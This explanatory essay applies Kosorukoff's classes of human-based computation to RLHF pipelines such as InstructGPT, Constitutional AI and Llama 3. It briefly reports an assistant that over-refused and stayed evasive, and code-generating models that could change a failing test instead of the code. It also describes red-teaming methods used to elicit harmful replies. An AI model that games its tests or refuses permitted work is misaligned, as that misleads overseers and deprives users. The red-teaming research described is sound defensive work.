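# Can human feedback that only ranks a model's outputs teach it anything it does not already produce? Kosorukoff's classes of human-based computation applied to RLHF

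## Who proposes and who chooses: Kosorukoff's classes and the basics of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and AI companies now use it as one of several stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the best-known form, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the best one but writes nothing. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones people prefer.

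Ordinary users sometimes do a small part of this work. ChatGPT has at times shown two responses to one prompt and asked, "Which response do you prefer?" In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user objected that the two responses sometimes differed only by a capital letter, and that at other times both were wrong but the user could still only pick one. The user thought it was enough to have simpler buttons like those in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to like, dislike, modify or share a response. Another forum user, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, asked OpenAI to add a field for a sentence or two of comment. Under Google's *Feedback* policy, users of its developer tool AI Studio can both vote between two responses and submit written comments. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features,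 treats such design decisions as important because they amplify some users' perspectives and concerns and marginalise others.

A click on one of two answers does not by itself describe the third answer that the person wanted. If people only rank what a model wrote, can the model learn to give an answer it would never have written, or does the ranking only make some of the answers it could already give more likely? In 2000 the computer scientist Alex Kosorukoff classified systems that combine people and computers by who performs two roles, innovation and selection. Innovation, or proposing, means producing a new candidate by writing one from scratch, altering an existing one or combining several. Selection, or choosing, means judging which existing candidates are better, whether by picking, ranking or scoring them. The ChatGPT user could choose but not propose. Human input limited to choosing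 is selection-only feedback, and the answers shown for one prompt, usually two to four, are the candidate set.

### Variation and selection

Kosorukoff's two roles come from the genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates biological evolution. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions, each stored as a string of data that serves as its genes. A fitness function scores each candidate, and candidates with higher scores get more offspring. Recombination forms offspring by joining parts of two parents, and mutation changes some genes at random. The offspring make up the next generation, and the cycle repeats. In the one-max problem, a standard exercise, each candidate is a row of ones and zeros, its fitness is the number of ones, and the goal is a row of all ones. With 24 positions, a random row holds about twelve ones, and the chance that it is all ones is one in 16.8 million.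 The algorithm doesn't have to draw the perfect row in one try, because it accumulates small gains over generations. A row with fifteen ones leaves more copies than a row with ten, and a mutation can turn one of those copies into a row with sixteen.

The computer artist Karl Sims used the same cycle to breed pictures. In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, Sims (1991) explains that selection acts on the finished individual, such as an image on a screen, and is generally not random, while variation acts on the genes behind the image and usually is random. Whoever judges the images therefore doesn't need to understand the genes, and different agents can handle selection and variation.

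### The four classes

A computer or a human can fill each of the two roles, proposing and choosing, so there are four combinations. Encyclopedia accounts of human-based computation credit Kosorukoff's 2000 paper with this scheme, and the two-letter labels come from those accounts. The first letter stands for the agent that proposes and the second for the agent that chooses, with C for computer and H for human.

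| | Computer proposes | Human proposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer chooses** | CC: genetic algorithm | HC: computerized tests; programming tournaments such as Core War |
| **Human chooses** | CH: interactive genetic algorithm | HH: human-based genetic algorithm |

In the CC class, software both proposes variants and chooses among them, as in the one-max problem, and people only write the program and define fitness. In the CH class, software generates the variants and a person picks the ones to breed from. Animal breeding has the same structure, with nature supplying the variation and the breeder deciding which animals reproduce.

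The HC class reverses the roles, so people propose and the computer chooses. In Core War, a game from 1984, players write programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer. A tournament determines which programs survive, and the players copy, alter and combine the successful strategies before the next one. A computerized test is also in this class, because a person produces the answer and software marks it. In the HH class, people both propose and choose, and the computer only coordinates.

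The number after the letters HH shows how many kinds of innovation people can perform. HH1 systems let people contribute new items, as on the link-sharing site Digg, where users submitted links and voted on them. HH2 systems also let people alter items. The usual example is a wiki, where anyone can start a page or edit an existing one. HH3 systems add recombination, which joins parts of several candidates, so they cover every operation of a genetic algorithm. A lowercase h marks a system that limits people's power to choose. The first wiki, in 1995, is an example because readers had no way to return to an earlier version of a page until a revision history was added in 2002.

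The full scheme has a third dimension, which is who or what organises the process by storing the candidates, deciding which of them each participant sees, and starting the next round. The table assumes that a computer does this. An essay prize in which a human secretary collects entries from some people and sends them to others for judging would match the HH cell, except that its organiser is human.

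### From Biomorphs to the Free Knowledge Exchange

The interactive genetic algorithm was the first of the two kinds that involve people. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, traces the field to Biomorphs, which the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote to accompany his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The program draws branching figures from a handful of numerical genes. Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that the first version had about nine. The screen showed a parent surrounded by fourteen offspring, which differed because mutation slightly raised or lowered the value of a gene. The user clicked an offspring, which moved to the centre and produced fourteen of its own. Over many generations the figures came to look like insects and flowers.

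Users could breed a wide range of figures by clicking, but only those the genes allowed. Dawkins later raised the number of genes from nine to sixteen, adding some for symmetry and some for segmentation, the repetition of a body part along an axis, as in a centipede. He reported that this dramatically increased the range of figures a user could breed, but that the range was still limited. He had to program the segmentation gene himself, because no sequence of clicks on the old figures would have created it. In Arthromorphs, a later program he wrote with the Apple programmer Ted Kaehler, changes on that scale arose inside the software without a programmer's help.

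Sims met the same boundary when he grew three-dimensional plants from 21 genetic parameters. Users picked one or two individuals to reproduce from a display of 20 to 40, and they could also mate two plants. In the method that Sims used most, each gene comes from one parent or the other with equal probability, so two parents that differ in all 21 genes have about two million possible children. But Sims notes that a fixed list of parameters still puts "solid boundaries on the set of possible phenotypes", meaning the individuals that can ever appear. For his images he therefore replaced the list with small programs. A mutation could wrap a formula in a new function or swap part of it for a new random expression, so the space of possible images could grow during the search. The user still just looked at the images and picked the good ones. Dawkins and Sims had both widened the range of results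 by changing the proposer, without asking more of the chooser.

People were the scarce resource in these systems. Takagi's short definition of interactive evolutionary computation is evolutionary computation with a human user in place of the fitness function. The applications in the survey range from music to fitting hearing aids, where nobody can write down a formula for what sounds right. Because users tire, Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations, with a population small enough to fit on one screen or, for sounds, to remember.

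Kosorukoff also had people propose solutions as well as choose among them. His Free Knowledge Exchange, a website launched in 1998, let users work together on problems in ordinary language. They could contribute solutions, alter them, combine them with cut-and-paste controls and evaluate the results. *Interactive One-Max Problem ...* (Cheng and Kosorukoff, 2004) compares the two kinds of algorithm on a colour-matching task and identifies the website as the first application of a human-based genetic algorithm. Kosorukoff analysed the method in papers from 2000 and 2001.

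Cheng and Kosorukoff explain that the idea came mainly from outsourcing, in which a business hands operations outside its core competence to outsiders competent to choose their own methods. Interactive algorithms had already outsourced evaluation, and Kosorukoff outsourced variation too. He had little choice with text, because nobody at the time knew how to make software recombine natural language. A program can cut two strings of bits at the same point and swap the ends, but doing the same to two paragraphs usually produces nonsense. Users of the Free Knowledge Exchange could also choose which operation to perform next, so nobody had to stay in the role of judge.

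Language models have since removed the technical obstacle. They can write, alter and merge passages of prose, work for which Kosorukoff needed people. In the best-known form of RLHF, the model proposes passages and people choose among them, as the Biomorphs user chose among insect-like shapes.

### How RLHF turns choices into training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

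The first step matters because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, so a model with only that training continues a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with scraps of web text about faith-based organisations and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later training steps, replied in two sentences and stopped.

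Researchers had already tried parts of this recipe outside language. In TAMER, people scored an agent's actions one by one, and the software learned a reward model from the scores. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's preferences between stretches of play by agents in Atari games. Lambert takes the three-step version for language models from InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022.

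Candidate answers in RLHF come from sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and software draws one token at a time, so the same prompt can yield a different answer on each run. This randomness supplies the variation, as mutation did in Biomorphs. A person then compares the candidate answers, and developers store the result as pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, so a ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

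The usual rule for turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula also works in reverse. If three people in four prefer A, then A leads by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so adding five points to both answers leaves it unchanged, and a comparison of two dreadful answers can yield the same lead as a comparison of two excellent ones. The model also assumes that everyone judges on one common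 scale. A three-to-one split might instead come from two groups who want different things, which a single score per answer cannot represent.

The third step keeps producing answers that people have not compared, so developers train a reward model to score them. They usually start from a copy of the instruction-following model and adapt it to output one number instead of text. For each stored pair, training adjusts the reward model so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives a higher probability to the person's choice, which means raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Because the reward model takes text as input, it can score an answer that no person has seen. The accuracy of that score depends on how well the model generalises from the comparisons, and Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

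Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the language model. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe its core objective as finding a policy, a rule for selecting actions, that approximately maximises the expected total reward. In RLHF the policy is the language model and its actions are the tokens it writes. Software takes a prompt, samples answers from the current model and scores each with the reward model. It then updates the language model's parameters to make the tokens of better-scoring answers more probable and those of worse-scoring answers less so. This repeats for many rounds, each sampling from the updated model. In instruction training, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce a given text token by token. In RLHF the reward model scores the whole response, and the language model gets examples of what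 to avoid as well as what to prefer.

With nothing to restrain it, this loop would push the model towards any kind of text that the reward model happens to overrate, and could damage abilities the model had before. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, the model from which preference training starts. For an answer *y* to a given prompt, the quantity to maximise becomes

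$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π_ref(*y*) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its account of RLHF from these parts: preference data, a Bradley-Terry reward model, and a KL-penalised form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each single update small. The model that strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty has an exact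 formula, on which much of the argument about the limits of choosing depends.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, has the same penalised objective but needs no separate reward model or sampling loop. It trains the model directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, instead of a human judgement.

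In Kosorukoff's terms, the comparison step of RLHF is CH, since the model writes the answers and a person picks among them. The reinforcement learning step is harder to place, because one computer proposes and another chooses, but the second learned its standard from people. In 2001 Takagi distinguished an "analytical" approach, which builds a model of human evaluation and puts it in the optimisation loop, from interactive evolution, which puts the person in the loop directly because a perfect model of someone's preferences is hard to build. User fatigue had already driven some researchers towards the first approach, and Takagi counted 16 papers on predicting users' ratings. RLHF takes that approach much further, since a reward model can score millions of answers, while a Biomorphs user lost patience after a few dozen generations at most.

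When a user clicks a biomorph, Dawkins's program replaces the parent but keeps the same rule for generating mutations. RLHF instead uses preferences to change the parameters of the proposer, the model that writes the answers. Its later answers therefore come from a new distribution, even for prompts on which nobody gave feedback.

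## Where people propose and where they only choose in real training pipelines

Kosorukoff's scheme assumes one kind of candidate, since everything in a genetic algorithm's population is a possible solution, so it is enough to ask who proposes solutions and who chooses among them. Training a language model takes at least three kinds of text that a person or machine has to write: inputs (the prompts), outputs (the answers), and criteria (the written standards for judging whether an answer is good). Suppose a tenant wants help with a letter from a landlord. Whoever types the request proposes an input. Someone who writes an explanation of the letter for the model to imitate proposes an output. Someone who writes the rule "name the deadline in the first sentence" proposes a criterion. Someone who picks the better of two machine-written explanations proposes none of these.

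A pipeline can therefore be selection-only for outputs even though people write all of its prompts and standards. Prompts also affect which outputs people can choose from, because the model samples its answers in response to each prompt. Someone who writes an unusual prompt sees answers that earlier prompts did not produce, without having written any part of them. Users of Biomorphs could not do this, because they could click on a figure but not request one.

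### Six documented pipelines

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who both wrote example answers and ranked the model's (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The same year, Anthropic trained an assistant on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Anthropic then had a model make some of those choices by applying principles that people had written (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*, 2022). For Llama 3, Meta added a step in which annotators could rewrite the answer they preferred (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

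Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the recipe to sound in *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report*. Their model, from the company StepFun, reads text aloud and changes the emotion or style of a recording. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) train models on writing and instruction-following tasks without human preference labels.

The class in the last column of the table refers only to the answers. A "copied selector" is a reward model, which is trained to imitate people's choices.

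| Pipeline and stage | Who writes the prompts | Who writes the answers | Who or what chooses | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: demonstrations | Users and labelers | Labelers | Almost no choice | HC, nearly without selection |
| InstructGPT: rankings | Users and labelers | Model, 4 to 9 per prompt | Labelers | CH |
| InstructGPT: reinforcement learning | Users | Model | Reward model | CC, copied selector |
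| Helpful and harmless assistant: comparisons | Crowdworkers | Model, 2 per turn | Crowdworkers | CH |
| Constitutional AI: revisions | Crowdworkers and a model | Model drafts and rewrites | Almost no choice | Computer proposes, nobody chooses |
| Constitutional AI: harmlessness comparisons | Crowdworkers and a model | Model, 2 per prompt | Model applying people's principles | CC, human criteria |
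| Llama 3: comparisons and edits | Annotators | Two models, sometimes then an annotator | Annotators | CH, becoming HH where someone edits |
| Llama 3: sampled fine-tuning answers | Annotators | Model, 10 to 30 per prompt | Reward model | CC, copied selector |
| Step-Audio-EditX: ratings | Users | Model, 20 per prompt | Annotators | CH |
| Weng and colleagues: reinforcement learning | Existing datasets, plus synthetic prompts | Model | Models and code | CC, machine-written criteria |

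Inputs have a selection step too. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who used an earlier version on OpenAI's website, and software then removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per user. This is HC for inputs, because people propose and a computer chooses. Labelers wrote prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, because customers rarely sent instruction-like prompts to the older GPT-3 models. For the final training stage, Yan and colleagues kept only the prompts that were hardest for their model.

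### Who writes the answers

For InstructGPT's demonstration stage, labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The stage is formally HC, since people propose and software does the rest, but the software barely chooses. Weak programs in Core War lose and drop out, whereas fine-tuning raises the probability of every demonstration, including the mediocre ones. Kosorukoff's notation has no letter for a stage in which nobody chooses. The only selection happened before and after training, when OpenAI picked labelers by a screening test and picked the final version of the fine-tuned model by its reward-model score.

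The same project included a small contest that fits HC much better. To compare plain GPT-3 fairly with the new model, two researchers each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. Each entered two candidates, and the winner was the one that got GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

Meta's later pipelines took a smaller share of their answers from people. *Llama 2* (2023) describes annotators writing responses for fine-tuning, which they were told to make informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. For Llama 3, most of the training data came from models. Software sampled between 10 and 30 answers to each annotator's prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning data. Meta considered it largely impractical to have people annotate very long documents, which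 are slow and tedious to read, so earlier Llama 3 models wrote both the questions and the answers.

People still supplied inputs where the model was weak. Meta listed mathematical skills, identified the ones Llama 3 did badly on, and asked people for problems that would exercise them. The model then wrote step-by-step solutions, and software kept those that reached the correct answer.

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's 2022 assistant by reinforcement learning alone, based on crowdworkers' choices, with no stage of human demonstrations. But the first model the crowdworkers saw had already learned to behave as if a set of sample conversations preceded every chat, so some example answers came before the first human choice.

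Editing falls between writing an answer and choosing one. Llama 3's annotators talked with the models, compared two answers at each turn and marked how much better the preferred one was. Meta then encouraged them to improve the preferred answer, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. An annotator who edits the text performs alteration, which puts the stage in HH2 for that answer. An annotator who instructs the model proposes a new input, but the model still produces the new output.

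When an annotator edited an answer, the Llama 3 pipeline ranked the edited version above the chosen answer, and the chosen answer above the rejected one. The reward model learned from that ranking to give similar text high scores. But the language model had to produce such text itself before a high score could reinforce it. Fine-tuning or DPO on the edited text would raise its probability directly, even if the model had never sampled anything like it.

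Step-Audio-EditX similarly uses human performances. Voice actors recorded one clip of about ten seconds for each emotion and speaking style. A voice-cloning program used the clips to generate neutral and expressive versions of the same sentence, and a scoring model trained on a small set of human annotations removed pairs whose contrast wasn't clear enough. To teach the system to add laughter, breathing and fillers such as "uhm", Yan and colleagues used real recordings as the target and synthesised a plain version as the input. People therefore supplied examples of what the model should sound like before anyone rated its own output.

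### What people can report when they choose

InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Anthropic's crowdworkers saw two answers at each turn and continued the conversation from the one they chose. Yan and colleagues used many more candidates than usual, with annotators rating 20 recordings per prompt on a five-point scale for correctness, rhythm and intonation, and naturalness.

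Twenty candidates can form up to 190 pairs, but Yan and colleagues kept only pairs whose ratings differed by more than three points. If the ratings were whole numbers from one to five, only pairs with one recording rated five and the other rated one would qualify. Having more candidates gives people a better chance of hearing a good recording, but if all 20 recordings for a prompt are poor, that prompt produces no training pair.

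Other developers also discard judgements. Meta left out pairs that annotators considered close, and Anthropic dropped comparisons that a crowdworker marked with the weakest preference. Meta also took the two answers in each pair from different models to make them less alike.

The open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) let annotators reject both answers, an option that most comparison interfaces lack. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers, which came from two of 17 models. Each annotator could say which answer was better and by how much, or mark "Neither response is valid". If even one annotator chose that option, the developers removed the example. The ChatGPT user who complained that both responses were wrong could have recorded that here, but doing so would only have removed the pair from the reward model's training data.

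Crowdworkers in Anthropic's project only chose between the model's answers, but the pipeline depended heavily on their ability to invent requests. They wrote their side of every conversation, and the company selected them for how well they wrote. It did so because Bai and colleagues guessed that good writers who held interesting conversations would also be better judges, and because their writing was easier to spot-check than their choices. About 20 people had produced some 80% of the early data, and the researchers assessed them mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time.

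### The reward model as a copied selector

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, which makes it CC, like the one-max problem. But unlike one-max's exact fitness function, a reward model only estimates what people would choose.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the quality of this copy by splitting their labelers into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's preferences correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Labelers agreed with one another about 72.6% of the time. So on familiar kinds of answers, the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler would.

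A reward model can do much worse on unfamiliar text. Anthropic's researchers wrote a test question about how US presidential elections work, along with two replies. In one, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent explanation with errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors in all. Anthropic's preference models (its term for reward models) strongly favoured the fluent reply. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had been trained only on answers written by a model. If so, a selector trained on selection-only feedback may also misjudge answers that people write or edit later.

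People can correct the reward model by comparing new outputs. Anthropic collected new comparisons of its latest models' outputs and retrained roughly once a week for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred the models trained this way. Meta repeated its process in six rounds. In such pipelines, stages where people select among the model's outputs (CH) alternate with stages where the reward model selects (CC).

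Software can also choose without imitating people. Llama 3 generated the problems, solutions and tests for about a million synthetic programming dialogues, and Meta kept only those in which the code passed every check. Meta had found that training its largest model on data the model itself had generated did not help and could make it worse. Running the code added information from outside the model. This is CC with a selector much closer to the exact fitness function of one-max, although the model wrote the tests and, when a program failed one, could change the test instead of the program.

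Meta filtered its training data for quality with both the reward model and a Llama 3 model prompted to rate examples. The two often disagreed, and Meta kept examples that either one rated highly. Both filters were software, so both get the label CC, even though the reward model learned from people's comparisons and the Llama 3 model followed written instructions.

### Red-teaming as a way to collect data

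In red-teaming, people or programs probe a model for harmful outputs, and developers use the results to train the model to avoid such outputs. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts from 324 US crowdworkers. Each worker picked a topic, wrote a short plan and then held a conversation with a model, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two answers, and at the end rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful", so each worker also supplied an unwritten criterion. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts.

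The researchers trained a preference model on these choices that gave harmful answers low scores. One system sampled 16 answers and showed only the two that scored as least harmful, and another used the scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The red-teamers proposed thousands of situations that developers might not have thought of, but they did not write the replies that the assistant should have given, which had to come from the model's own samples.

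Bai and colleagues trained their assistant on comparisons of this kind. They wrote that choosing the worse answer at every turn explores bad behaviour thoroughly but is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Their assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. In *Constitutional AI*, they attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. Workers could choose "I can't answer that" over a harmful reply, but they had no way to ask for a refusal that gave reasons if neither answer contained one.

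A language model can also write the attempts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The classifier had learned from an earlier dataset of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots, so the procedure is CC with another selector that learned from human data. In one variant, questions that had drawn offensive replies were more likely to serve as examples for new questions, much as fitter candidates leave more offspring in a genetic algorithm.

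Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the question-writing model more effective. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. A weaker setting produced questions that were about as varied as human-written ones and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% to 19% for the machine methods, and the researchers concluded that the two approaches find different failures. They also warned that the classifier could miss some harmful replies, which generating more questions would not reveal.

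That project produced a collection of chatbot failures. Perez and colleagues suggested removing some examples from the chatbot's training data, changing its written instructions and blocking certain phrases, but none of these remedies supplies a better reply. For Llama 2, Meta obtained better replies separately, by having annotators write answers to risky prompts. It gave them examples of the kinds of response that could harm users and told them to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

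Ordinary users can also report failures. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, may include feedback and bug reports, as well as data that users have explicitly allowed it to use for training. Unlike a thumbs-down, which is only a choice, a bug report can describe a new situation and even give the answer the user wanted. Paid workers still contribute too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, has a subsection on crowd workers in its account of how the company trained the model.

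### Constitutions and rubrics: people propose the criteria

In Constitutional AI, people write the standards and the model rewrites its own answers to meet them. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harm in ordinary language. They started with a model already trained on people's choices to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 red-teaming prompts. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these and a model had written the rest. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer up to four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

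As with InstructGPT's demonstrations, almost nobody chooses in this stage, but here a computer does the proposing instead of people. One of the stage's purposes was to give the next stage better answers to choose from without asking people to write any. Bai and colleagues expected this to reduce the amount of exploration (trial-and-error search for better answers) that reinforcement learning would need.

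In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to one of the principles. These choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness were used to train a preference model. When the choosing model wrote out its reasoning first, it gave one option nearly all the probability in every comparison, and assistants trained on those verdicts gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore kept the probability of each option between 40% and 60%.

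The letters CC describe this second stage correctly but leave out the people who wrote the principles. They also leave out a person when applied to genetic algorithms, where someone has to define fitness. A constitution is in effect a fitness function written in ordinary language, which a model has to interpret. It is also quick to change. When some versions of the assistant became harsh or tacked on stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and judged that the answers improved. With human labels, changing the objective this way would have required new comparisons.

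Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human judgements of harm. But Anthropic had told them to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the older model was trained on data gathered before that instruction existed. Part of the preference may therefore come from the new criterion rather than from replacing human choosers with a model.

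Weng and colleagues had a model, OpenAI's GPT-5, write the criteria as well. For each prompt, it wrote a rubric, a list of weighted requirements for a good answer. Another model turned requirements such as length limits into code that could check them. Both steps came before the model in training answered anything, so every answer to a prompt was judged against the same list. A judging model then marked each requirement as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and separately gave the whole answer a score out of ten.

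Suppose a rubric has three requirements weighted 3, 2 and 1. An answer that meets the first, partly meets the second and misses the third earns (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67. If it also passes all its code checks, scoring 1, and gets an overall rating of seven out of ten, the equally weighted reward is the average of 0.67, 1 and 0.7, or 0.79. A Bradley-Terry reward model would return only a single number. The rubric shows where the answer lost points, although a requirement that nobody thought to include can affect only the overall rating.

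Training on these rewards raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 51.4 to 60.1 across five benchmarks of instruction-following and writing. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a judge ranks answers correctly, the strongest version of the rewards scored 85.1, and the best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 84.1.

No human ranked, rated or wrote answers for this stage, or wrote the individual rubrics. People contributed to the criteria only through the template that gave GPT-5 instructions for writing them. Each rubric item had to cover a single requirement, overlap little with the others and, where possible, separate good answers from merely acceptable ones.

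## The case that choosing can only reweight what the model already says

When annotators only choose between answers, a model wrote every answer they see. Some researchers conclude that training on these choices can make a model's existing answers more or less common but cannot add a new one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches this conclusion about models trained with verifiable rewards, whose reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model", the model before reinforcement learning. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as "amplifying patterns in the pretraining data". Both groups used automatic checks instead of human judges, but the same argument applies when people choose. Users of Biomorphs faced a similar limit because they could only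 choose among figures that a fixed set of genes could produce.

### The best balance between reward and penalty

Averaged over the current model's answers to a single prompt, the penalised reward that RLHF tries to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The best possible π has a simple form. Multiply each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

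$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why nothing does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the first formula makes the reference probabilities cancel and leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π\* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of this well-known proof.

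An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore still has zero probability after training, however high its reward. For any two other answers, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, only differences in reward affect the result.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayesian updating. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and rescales. Here the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence and the trained model is the posterior. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so an output that has zero probability under the reference model also has zero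 probability under the trained model.

Korbak and colleagues saw staying close to the prior as an advantage. A model trained on reward alone does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward were perfect and the training had explored every possible text. The penalty for moving away from the prior preserves the original model's fluency and variety.

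Suppose there are four possible answers for the tenant with the landlord's letter. The first is a vague summary, the second is an accurate explanation, and the third is an accurate explanation that opens with the deadline for replying. The fourth also points out that the notice is invalid, but the reference model never gives this answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | New probability, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
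|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague summary | 0.90 | 0 | 0.536 | 0.040 |
| Accurate | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.440 | 0.241 |
| Accurate, deadline first | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.024 | 0.719 |
| Spots the invalid notice | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For the third answer at β = 0.5, the exponential of 3/0.5 is about 403, so the answer's weight before rescaling is 0.0403. The four weights add up to 1.679, so its new probability is 0.0403/1.679, or about 0.024. This makes the answer about 240 times as likely as before, and the weaker penalty makes it about 7,200 times as likely. Reweighting can thus turn an answer that the model gave once in 10,000 attempts into its usual one. The fourth answer, which is the best of all, remains impossible at both settings.

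That zero comes from the penalty, which becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer to which the reference model gives none. Without the penalty, the objective would favour the fourth answer, since it has the highest reward. Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty when they compared training algorithms, following two earlier projects. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

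In runs without a penalty, the formula no longer rules out the fourth answer, so the case for a limit depends on sampling. The model still learns only from answers it samples, and it never samples an answer with zero probability.

### An answer that people hardly ever see

The table also takes the rewards as known. Korbak and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that they, too, took the reward model as given. But in RLHF the rewards have to come from people's choices among the answers they see.

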